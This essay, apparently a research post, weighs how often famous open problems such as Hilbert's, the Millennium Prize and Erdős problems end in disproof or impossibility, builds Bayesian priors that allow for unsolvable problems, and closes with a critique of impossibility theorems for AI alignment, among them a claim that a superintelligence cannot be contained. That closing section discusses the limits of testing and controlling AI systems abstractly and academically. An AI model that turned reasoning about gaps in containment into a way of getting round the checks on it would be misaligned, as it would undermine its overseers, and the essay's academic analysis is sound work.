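Max Dehn found his counterexample with a quantity that cutting leaves unchanged. It uses a function f that assigns a number to every angle, with f(α + β) = f(α) + f(β) and f(180°) = 0. The quantity is the sum, over all edges of a solid, of the edge's length times f of the angle between the two faces that meet there. Cutting an edge in two, or splitting its angle, does not change the total. A cut can also create new edges, but the angles around each of them add up to 180 or 360 degrees, so their contributions sum to zero.

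Every angle between adjacent faces of a cube is 90 degrees, so the cube's total is 0. In a regular tetrahedron the angle is about 70.5 degrees, which is not a rational multiple of 180 degrees. We can therefore choose f to equal 1 at that angle, which makes the tetrahedron's total positive. Because the two totals differ, no way of cutting turns one solid into the other.

Hilbert had expected this. He had asked for two tetrahedra that would show such cutting is not always possible. The third problem therefore counts as a "no", but not an unexpected one.

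Hilbert did ask for something impossible in the other three problems. In the tenth, he asked for a process that does not exist. In the fourteenth, he asked for a "proof of the finiteness" of certain systems of functions, and Masayoshi Nagata found a counterexample in 1959. In the twenty-first, he asked for a "proof of the existence" of certain differential equations, and Andrei Bolibrukh later found a counterexample.

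Hilbert also guessed wrong about the thirteenth problem, but this time he expected a negative answer. He wanted a proof that continuous functions of two variables are not enough to solve the general equation of degree seven, but in 1957 Vladimir Arnold and Andrei Kolmogorov proved that they are. One could code this as "yes", because a solution exists, or as "no", because what Hilbert wanted proved is false. The table doesn't count the problem as settled because Hilbert may have meant a broader question, which is still open.

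The continuum hypothesis is the clearest case of independence on the list. The second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic, could be another, depending on whether one thinks Gödel's theorem settled it. Four out of seven is a high rate of negative answers, but the sample is small. If the Riemann hypothesis stood for the whole eighth problem, the rate would be four out of eight.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

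In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. By December 2026 three had answers. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–03 and declined the prize, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Navier–Stokes problem turned out to have a negative answer. OpenAI has proved half of a fourth, the Yang–Mills problem, by showing that a theory of the strong nuclear force exists mathematically. Nobody has shown that the theory's particles have a smallest mass above zero. P versus NP, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Hodge conjecture remain open.

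The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Under the official description by Charles Fefferman, a proof of any one of four statements solves the problem. According to A and B, every flow that starts smooth stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. According to C and D, some flow that starts smooth breaks down under some smooth outside force. A and C are about a fluid that fills infinite space, while B and D are about a fluid whose motion repeats at regular distances.

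OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, although the fluid's energy stays finite.

Critics called the specially designed force a loophole, 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*. They had a point, because A and C are not opposites. A fluid could break down under one carefully chosen force and still stay smooth whenever no force acts on it. OpenAI answered the problem as written, but Scientific American notes that most experts write it without the force because they assumed the force made no difference to blow-up. Fefferman, however, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved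 One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, also with a Lean version, that blow-up can happen with no outside force. The problem therefore counts as a "no" on either reading. As Tao explains, the proof starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

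Whether the result went against expectation depends on the year. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method of constructing blow-up with an outside force, told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts had come to widely expect blow-up, with or without a force.

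Counting prizes would give one solved problem instead of three. 陳 reports that the rules require publication and at least two years of acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends the "unhurried nature" of the evaluation.

### Erdős's problems

Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On 17 October 2026 the site listed 336 as proved, 139 as disproved and 101 as otherwise solved, a group that includes questions without a yes-or-no answer. The other 645 were open or unresolved. Disproofs were 29 per cent of the problems either proved or disproved, which is the most useful figure for judging how yes-or-no questions turn out. They were 24 per cent of all solved problems and 11 per cent of the whole list.

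Twelve problems had an independence label. Three were fully independent of ZFC, three had been shown only to be unprovable in ZFC, and six had been shown only to be impossible to refute in it. Willems groups all twelve with the unresolved problems. The database also flagged 11 statements as ambiguous, so independence and ambiguity together affected at most about 2 per cent of the list.

The resolved share rose from 35.5 per cent in the first snapshot, taken in September 2025, to 47.2 per cent in October 2026. Over that time the maintainers marked 177 existing problems as resolved, but they added so many new ones that the number unresolved rose from 640 to 645. Willems compares only the totals, which do not show whether disproofs have become more common. The October snapshot is also out of date, as it includes only one change after 9 September, although OpenAI's release of 6 October covered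 several Erdős problems.

The label "open" is also loose. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that it roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Some problems have therefore changed status recently because someone found an old answer.

The unit distance conjecture is a famous problem on this list that ended in a disproof. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and cleverer choices of spacing do slightly better. He conjectured that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the maximum number of pairs is less than n to that power once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved this, meaning that for some fixed exponent above 1 the bound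 fails for arbitrarily large n. Bloom notes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

A smaller test avoids some of the database's problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty before the AI systems tried them. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved another, and four other models settled none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to three proofs and two disproofs. Two disproofs among five settled conjectures is compatible with a long-run disproof rate of about 5 to 85 per cent.

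Both disproved conjectures were Erdős's. One, from 1931, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem", concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8}. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

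### OpenAI's release and an older list from computer science

Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues classify 78, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. They classify most of the rest as general proofs, which can prove or disprove a statement, so the share of negative answers is higher than 21 per cent. For example, the proof that no algorithm decides whether equations have rational solutions is a negative answer but not a counterexample. OpenAI says the release fully solves 63 per cent of the problems. If all the counterexamples are among the fully solved problems, they make up a third of that group.

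Even a complete count would depend on the model as well as the problems. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to it, and a model that is better at finding counterexamples than at building long proofs would produce more negative answers. Some of the refutations also concern special cases of conjectures already known to be false in general. For example, the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that Borsuk's conjecture, about cutting a shape into smaller pieces, fails in nine dimensions. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai had refuted it in much higher dimensions in 1993.

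The computer scientists Michael Garey and David Johnson compiled an older list for their 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability*. It has 12 problems for which nobody then knew either a fast algorithm or a proof of NP-hardness. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An NP-hard problem, such as 3-SAT, has a fast algorithm only if every problem in NP has one.

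Researchers later found fast algorithms for five of the 12, including linear programming and testing whether a number is prime. They proved five others NP-hard, including finding the fewest colours needed to colour the edges of a network so that no two edges that meet have the same colour. OpenAI's release adds a fast algorithm for scheduling tasks on three identical machines. That leaves graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

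Five of the 11 settled problems therefore ended in a negative answer, which is that no fast algorithm exists. This answer is conditional, because all five have fast algorithms if P equals NP.

### What distorts the counts

Whether a result counts as a proof or a disproof can depend on wording alone. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer was known to be 5, 6 or 7, if the axioms determine it. Adamczewski and Bloom needed statements that a model could prove or disprove, so they replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. At least two of them must be false if the axioms determine the answer. OpenAI's release shows that five colours are not enough, which disproves the conjecture that the answer is 5 but would only be partial progress on the original question.

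Counterexamples may also be easier to find and check than general proofs. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Checking it only requires computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two given points to the same place.

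The Erdős database suggests a similar imbalance. It labels 25 open problems as falsifiable, meaning a finite counterexample could disprove them, and only seven as verifiable, meaning a finite example could prove them. Seventy per cent of the disproofs have Lean versions, compared with 54 per cent of the proofs, perhaps because disproofs tend to be shorter or more recent.

Not every disproof is a lucky find, however. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite networks need infinitely many colours even though every finite part is very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra disproved this with an argument about all such networks, showing that three colours are always enough if the finite parts are close enough to needing only two. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai reported its refutation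 in November 2026, after decades of work on the conjecture.

Compilers also remove or repair faulty questions, which lowers the count of ill-posed problems. When an Erdős problem contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, rejected Vaught's conjecture in logic because the available version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis. Questions outside mathematics are rarely screened this way, so a rate of 1 or 2 per cent for vague statements should not apply to them.

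Some lists contain tasks that may have no solution. FrontierMath: Open Problems asks AI systems to construct objects that a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems are unsolvable in that form. The group removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. The estimate is a judgement, but unlike counts of solved problems, it includes problems that nobody has settled.

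Those missing cases could change the Erdős figure greatly. There are 633 unresolved problems without an independence label. If we treat them all as yes-or-no questions, the share of disproofs, now 29 per cent, would fall to 13 per cent if all turned out true and rise to 70 per cent if all turned out false. Neither extreme is plausible, but the current figure will hold only if the remaining problems resemble the solved ones. They may not, because true and false conjectures can take different lengths of time to resolve.

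### Whether mathematicians try hard enough to disprove

Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in an interview that many conjectures are false and that his colleagues should try harder to refute them (Laurens, 2025, *Igor Pak : "Beaucoup de conjectures mathématiques sont fausses"*). The best-known open problems are often statements that specialists believe but cannot prove, so most of the work goes into proving them.

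Pak and two colleagues refuted one such statement, the bunkbed conjecture. It concerns two copies of a network, one above the other like bunk beds, with some matching points joined by vertical posts and some of the other connections deleted at random. The conjecture was that a point is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own level as to that point's copy on the other level. Small examples support this, but the counterexample they found has thousands of points. IFLScience quotes Pak's explanation of why nobody had looked for one: "Why look for a counterexample if the conjecture is so obviously true?"

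The Navier–Stokes problem gives his view some support. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else working on blow-up with a smooth force, although the official description had allowed that approach since 2000. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to refute it, and one group found the refutation within days.

The results for the 68 Erdős conjectures are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra disproved the one about infinite networks in all six attempts, once for only $47, which suggests that mathematicians had neglected to look for a disproof. But it also proved another conjecture in all four attempts, for $154 to $249 per attempt, so mathematicians had missed an affordable proof too.

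A disproof rate of 29 per cent does not by itself show that mathematicians divide their effort badly between proving and disproving conjectures. To judge that, we would need to know how much work they put into each and how much more they would have found by shifting some of it. Pak's argument does weaken one common reason for believing a conjecture, the lack of a known counterexample, because few people may have looked for one.

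## Difficulty priors that include the chance of no solution

Counts of how earlier problems ended can suggest how likely a new problem is to have no solution. Working out how much that probability should change as attempts fail also requires a difficulty prior. This is a probability distribution over the effort the problem will take, set before work begins, and it must include some probability that no amount of effort will be enough.

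### A threshold of unknown size

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, proposed a simple prior in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a threshold D, the amount of effort people must put in to solve it completely, and any less effort doesn't solve it at all. The model is for one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. It does not suit a task like giving every child a laptop, because planners can estimate the cost.

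Cotton-Barratt treats the order of magnitude of the difficulty D as unknown if no range from X to 10X has more than about a 30 per cent chance of containing D. A log-uniform prior is then convenient, because it gives every tenfold increase in effort within a range the same chance of containing the solution. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by effort z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). With x = 1 and y = 1,000,000, the chance reaches 50 per cent at 1,000 units, and each doubling of the total effort adds about 5 percentage points.

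Someone who has no idea how difficult a problem is might prefer a prior that looks the same at every scale. After effort x has failed, this leads to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the difficulty D exceeds z is (x/z)^α for z ≥ x. A smaller α puts more probability on enormous difficulties.

Cotton-Barratt concedes that a Pareto distribution assigns no probability to the problem being unsolvable, whereas "some problems will turn out to be impossible". The same is true of a log-uniform prior. In the comments, a reader asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that the essay should have mentioned that it assumes the task is possible, and suggested using the model for the chance of success if it is. Another reader could not see how to update both the difficulty and the chance that the task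 is possible at once. Cotton-Barratt answered that this is fairly simple with a log-uniform prior and offered to work an example.

### Updating after failure

Let p be a point mass on unsolvability, a lump of prior probability given to the case that no amount of effort will solve the problem. The remaining 1 − p is log-uniform from x to y. After z units of effort without success, there are two possibilities:

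- The problem is unsolvable. This had probability p, and failure was then certain.
- The problem is solvable but needs more than z units. This had probability (1 − p) × ln(y/z)/ln(y/x).

The new probability of unsolvability is p divided by the sum of the two:

p / (p + (1 − p) × ln(y/z)/ln(y/x))

Suppose the prior probability p that a problem has no solution is 20 per cent, and that the effort needed to solve it, if it is solvable, is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from x = 1 to y = 10⁶ units. If 1,000 units of effort don't solve it, half of that range is ruled out. The solvable cases shrink from 80 to 40 per cent of the original total, so the probability that the problem is unsolvable rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33 per cent. After 100,000 units without a solution, only a sixth of the range is left, and the probability is 60 per cent.

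The chance of success in the next tenfold increase also rises. The prior assigned 13.3 per cent of the probability to each tenfold step. After 1,000 units without success, the chance for the next step is 0.133/0.6, or 22 per cent, and after 100,000 units it is 40 per cent. The table compares this prior with two others that have the same p.

| Prior if solvable | Next tenfold, at the start | Unsolvable, after 10³ | Next tenfold, after 10³ | Unsolvable, after 10⁵ | Next tenfold, after 10⁵ |
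|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform up to 10⁶ | 13% | 33% | 22% | 60% | 40% |
| Log-uniform up to 10¹² | 7% | 25% | 8% | 30% | 10% |
| Pareto with α = 0.5 | 55% | 89% | 8% | 99% | 1% |

After 1,000 units of failed effort, the probability that a problem is unsolvable ranges from 25 to 89 per cent, depending on the prior. Under the Pareto prior, 97 per cent of solvable problems would have been solved by then, so failure is strong evidence of unsolvability. Under the log-uniform prior up to 10¹², only a quarter would have been. People who do not know the scale of a problem have no good way to choose between these priors, so failure alone does little to distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one.

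The upper limit y has an especially large effect. If people spend 10⁶ units without success, the prior with that limit implies that the problem is certainly unsolvable, but only because it gives zero probability to solvable problems that need more than 10⁶ units.

### Searching a desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same calculation with a lost letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely. After n empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), the formula in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*. This chance falls from 80 per cent to 67 per cent after four empty drawers and 33 per cent after seven. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10 per cent to 17 and 33 per cent at the same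 points.

A log-uniform prior over eight tenfold steps, with p at 20 per cent, gives exactly these numbers. Each step corresponds to a drawer, but takes ten times as much effort to search as the one before. The chance of success in the next step can therefore rise while the chance per unit of effort falls. With the prior that stops at 10⁶, the next unit of effort has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success after 1,000 units, and about 1 in 580,000 after 100,000.

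People find it hard to work out how a failed search should change their expectations. Of 61 students asked about a letter that might be in a desk, 12 recognised that with each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. None gave a correct set of numbers. Many kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty, and others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 per cent. The researchers then reframed the problem as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter certain to be in one of the ten. In a later survey, 56 per cent of the answers to this version were correct. None of the students who solved it could solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus.

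Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened. For her, both kinds of hope fall, though more slowly. After seven random tries, the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 61 per cent, and the chance of finding it on the next try is down to 7.6 per cent. Much failed research is similar, because people repeat ideas that others have tried. The three hundred papers on squaring the circle, for example, contained far fewer than three hundred different ideas.

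### Cure models and false plateaus

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when some patients will never relapse. A cure model assumes that a share π of patients are cured, so the share still free of relapse at time t is π + (1 − π) × S(t), where S(t) is the share of uncured patients who have not yet relapsed. This has the same form as the denominator of the formula for unsolvability, with π in place of p. Over time, S(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at π. With enough patients and a long enough study, statisticians can estimate the cured share from the height of the plateau, although they can't tell which of the patients without a relapse are cured.

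The study has to last until nearly all the uncured patients have relapsed. Yuen and Musta (2026) point out in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* that a strict version of this condition is unrealistic, because some cancers return after 10 or 20 years. They propose calling follow-up "practically" sufficient if an uncured patient has less than, say, a 1 per cent chance of relapsing after the study ends.

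Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show how easily a plateau can mislead. They simulated 5,000 patients who would all eventually relapse, but whose risk of relapse rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended during the first lull, the curves levelled off with 55 to 60 per cent of patients free of relapse, and they passed standard tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up. When follow-up ended during the next lull, they levelled off at about 25 per cent and passed the same tests. A lull in mathematics could mislead in the same way if it ended only when someone found a new method.

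Deaths from other causes can also create a plateau. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. In a cure model, patients over 30 appeared slightly more likely to be cured, but Putter and Andersen found that these patients were more likely to die before they could relapse. Similarly, people can lose interest in a conjecture and stop working on it before anyone solves it.

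### Looking for a plateau among conjectures

If a noticeable share of conjectures can never be settled, a graph of the share still open against their age should level off. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020, for AI Impacts) includes such a graph for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits it closely, so half of the conjectures still open at any age are settled within the next 117 years. The graph does not level off, and it reaches zero at 750 years.

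This is weak evidence that every conjecture can be settled. The method Bergal used always ends at zero if someone has settled the longest-lasting conjecture in the data, so the last point depends on a single case. Bergal also notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would hide a plateau.

The data also do not go back far enough. With a half-life of 117 years, the unsettled share of solvable conjectures would take about 780 years to fall to 1 per cent, the level Yuen and Musta suggest. A shorter record can fit very different assumptions. If 20 per cent of conjectures could never be settled and the others had a half-life of 83 years, 73 per cent would still be open after 50 years and 50 per cent after 117 years, compared with 74 and 50 per cent on Bergal's curve. Even after 234 years, the shares would differ by only 6 percentage points (31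 against 25 per cent), and few conjectures are that old.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open. Their best simple description was a 1 per cent chance of resolution each year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. They tried four families of curves and could not tell which fitted best. None of the four allowed for conjectures that nobody can ever settle, but data too weak to separate those curves would also be unlikely to show whether a small share of conjectures can never be settled.

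Part of the difficulty is that mathematicians pose more conjectures every year. New additions to the list grew by about 2 per cent a year, so most of the conjectures on it are young. The number of mathematicians also grew, so a year of work in 1800 is not closely comparable to a year in 2000. Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41 per cent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. The problem is still open, but one miss at those odds is weak evidence against the method.

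*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, applies the rule to 206 conjectures that were open in 2022. After n years of failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). The rule predicts with 90 per cent confidence that people will settle 6 to 16 of the conjectures within three years, and 23 to 40 within ten.

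Under Laplace's rule, the chance that a conjecture stays open for n years is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero, so the rule assumes that every conjecture is eventually solved. If we add a 5 per cent prior chance that the conjecture is unsolvable, 50 years of failure raise that chance to 73 per cent. This rise is implausibly fast for a typical conjecture, and it happens because the rule assumes that most solvable conjectures are solved within a few years.

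### What a surge in effort shows

The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of the effort spent on it, and recent AI experiments provide better measures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent settled 9 of them, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The researchers reported the failures as well as the successes, so these figures show what a known amount of extra effort achieved.

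Solving nine of the 353 problems hardly changes the odds that any of the others is unsolvable. If 10 per cent of the original 353 were unsolvable, the share among the remaining 344 is 10.3 per cent. A much larger effort would tell us more, provided that it used new methods and did not just revisit old work.

The threshold model also leaves out the possibility that one discovery makes several problems easier at once. After the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The version they disproved says that a set of real numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. Long failure on several problems may therefore reflect a single missing idea.

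Solving a problem immediately removes the prior's point mass on "no solution". Some mathematicians had wondered whether the axioms could settle the Riemann hypothesis, until Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's internal Claude models, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts.

### Evidence that counts for more than failure

Odds make it easier to compare failure with other evidence. In the example with y = 10⁶, a prior of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4 that the problem is unsolvable, and 1,000 units of failure only double them to 1 to 2. If someone then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the problem is unsolvable as if it is solvable, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. It would take about 500,000 units of failure to reach the same odds without that evidence.

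A partial result can set a minimum for the probability that a problem has no solution. In 1961 Davis, Putnam and Robinson showed that Hilbert's tenth problem has no solution if a single polynomial relation of a certain kind exists. From then on, the procedure Hilbert asked for was at least as likely to be impossible as such a relation was to exist. Someone who thought the relation 70 per cent likely to exist should have been at least 70 per cent confident that the procedure was impossible, nine years before Matiyasevich found such a relation.

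Barrier proofs show that a whole class of methods cannot solve a problem, so nobody has to try each one. Levy and Solovay's theorem did this for the continuum hypothesis by ruling out large cardinal axioms as a way to settle it. How much a barrier proof should raise the estimated chance of no solution depends on how likely those methods had seemed to work. It may also leave open whether a solution exists. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that a large class of standard arguments can neither prove nor disprove that P equals NP. Most computer scientists concluded that they needed different methods, not that the question has no answer.

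Near misses are evidence that a solution exists if they would be rare without one. The Wright brothers' 1902 glides were good evidence that powered flight was possible, because they showed that a pilot could control an aircraft and left mainly the engine and propellers to build. Approximate ruler-and-compass trisections are no evidence for an exact one, because a ruler and compass can approximate any angle as closely as anyone likes, including angles they cannot construct exactly.

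### Deciding whether to continue

Cotton-Barratt's rule for decisions is to estimate the chance that the problem is solvable, using everything known today, and multiply it by the value the work would have if the problem were known to be solvable. In the example, after 1,000 units, the problem has a 67 per cent chance of being solvable and, if it is solvable, a one in three chance of being solved in the next tenfold step. The chance that the step succeeds is therefore 22 per cent. Someone who left out the point mass on impossibility would overestimate the value of that step by half.

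The next step takes 9,000 units of effort and has a 0.222 chance of success. If the whole amount has to be committed in advance, the step is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than 9,000/0.222, or about 40,500 units. This threshold was 67.5 units at the start, and after 100,000 units of effort it is 2.25 million. It rises because the effort each step requires grows much faster than its chance of success.

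The rule assigns no value to work on an impossible problem. This undervalues work that might produce an impossibility proof, which could save others wasted effort. The value of such a proof has to be added separately.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) seems to support persistence. It models a researcher who has many possible projects, at most one of which can succeed, and whose costs rise without limit. Each failure makes it less likely that any project will succeed but improves the odds for each one left. Benkert and Letina prove that if such a search is worth starting, it is never best to stop completely before finding the answer, so the search may go on for ever. In a model with only one project, by contrast, each failure lowers the researcher's hope until stopping is best.

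Their result is less extreme than it sounds, because the best plan is to search less and less in each period, and the total cost stays finite because some projects are always too expensive to try. They conclude that outsiders should be cautious about telling researchers to give up, and should look at how much effort continues as well as whether it continues. They also assume that the researcher never repeats a failed project, which is generous to real research.

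### The case against a point mass

One objection is that a point mass makes no practical difference. Someone who can spend at most 10⁶ units will fail both on a problem that needs 10¹² units and on one that is impossible, so a log-uniform prior with a very high upper limit would lead to the same decisions. Putter and Andersen's warning that nothing is known beyond the end of follow-up supports this objection, because no one could tell from a record of failures which prior is right.

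The objection holds as long as the budget and methods stay the same. If AI made a million times more effort available, a problem that needs 10¹² units of effort would come within reach, but an impossible one would not. An impossibility proof would also be a reason to change the goal or the permitted tools, whereas great difficulty might be a reason to wait. Keeping the two cases separate therefore matters most when someone is planning far ahead or could look for an impossibility proof.

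Another objection is that p is a guess that can dominate the result. With the Pareto prior in the table, a guess of 20 per cent rises to 89 per cent after 1,000 units without success. Leaving p out is also a guess, because it sets p to exactly zero, and no amount of failure can then raise it. It is better to try several values of p and several upper limits and see whether the decision changes. The shares of negative answers on lists of problems can help in choosing the values of p. If someone already has a slow method that is sure to work, such as checking a finite number of cases, then a solution exists and p really is zero.

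### Outcomes that may be nearly fixed in advance

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, generalises the idea, and grew out of a note by Cotton-Barratt. For example, a bill might have a 50 per cent chance of passing because the councillors are undecided, in which case lobbying may well change the result. It might also have a 50 per cent chance because the councillors will all follow a mayor who has already decided, but nobody knows which way. In that case, lobbying will probably achieve little.

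Let q be the chance of success that a very well-informed observer would give. Forethought assumes that each unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by the same amount. The gain in probability is then proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when q is a half and zero when q is 0 or 1. For someone unsure of q, the expected gain is proportional to m(1 − m) − v, where m and v are the mean and variance of their estimates of q. If q is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, which gives 0.09. If q were known to be 50 per cent, the figure would be 0.25, so the uncertainty reduces the expected gain by 64 per cent.

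Forethought applies this to whether humanity, if it survives, will reach a future close to the best possible. Its estimates put most of the probability near zero, and the spread lowers the expected value of working on the question by about 60 per cent. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, partly because past near misses with nuclear war make it hard to believe that survival was guaranteed. Forethought cautions that the formula alone cannot rank unrelated problems, because the shift produced by a unit of effort varies enormously between them.

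Let q be the chance that a problem will be solved without extra effort, and suppose the gain from extra effort is proportional to q(1 − q). If the problem is unsolvable, q is zero. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of this and that q is otherwise 50 per cent. The average q is then 40 per cent, and the expected gain is proportional to 0.20, compared with 0.24 if q were known to be 40 per cent. The chance of unsolvability therefore makes extra effort only a sixth less effective. If q were instead certain to be either 0 or 1, extra effort would achieve nothing, even with the same average. When choosing between problems, including AI alignment, the chance that a problem will be solved without extra effort can therefore matter as much as the chance that it is impossible.

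## Proposed impossibility theorems for AI alignment

A proof that AI alignment is impossible would be much stronger evidence than any record of failed attempts, and several researchers have published theorems that they present as something close to such a proof. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed these results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023) and sorted them by whether they rest on deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs or intractability. They found that some of the theorems were too specific to apply widely or relied on implicit assumptions. They concluded that the deductive ones rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which leaves open how much safety is possible without one.

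### Rice's theorem

Most of the deductive results rest on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as never printing the number 13, and not properties of its text, such as being under 100 lines long. If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

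1. Suppose an algorithm C decides the property. Let S be a program that runs for ever without printing anything, and assume that S lacks the property. (If S has it, swap "has" and "lacks" throughout.) Choose a program Q that has it.
2. For any machine M and starting tape w, write a new program B. Whatever input B receives, it first runs M on w and ignores the result. If that run ends, B then treats its own input exactly as Q would.
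3. If M halts on w, B does the same as Q, so it has the property. If M never halts on w, B does the same as S, so it lacks the property.
4. Applying C to B therefore reveals whether M halts on w. No algorithm can do this for every M and w, so C does not exist.

If someone can define harm exactly, "never harms anyone" is also a property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. Therefore, no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones.

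### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves directly that no algorithm can reliably test whether any given program will harm people. It describes a program that runs a machine T on an input I and then harms people. Running T harms nobody by itself, so the program does harm exactly when T halts on I. A reliable test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

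To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, takes the state of the world as input, and has a programming language with at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion, because a machine may meet all of them without ever carrying out the harmful operation when a simulation ends. The argument works only for a machine that would run any program it was given.

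The conclusion also depends on a strict definition of containment, under which a control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act in all other cases. A strategy that permits only actions it can prove harmless would not meet this definition, because it would sometimes block a harmless action. The theorem rules out a test that never permits a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one, but safety mainly requires the first of these.

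"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" reaches a much weaker conclusion than its title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are still confident, for practical purposes, that the programs are safe. They say computability theory cannot settle whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the machines with a given number of states that write the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem of whether a machine halts is undecidable.

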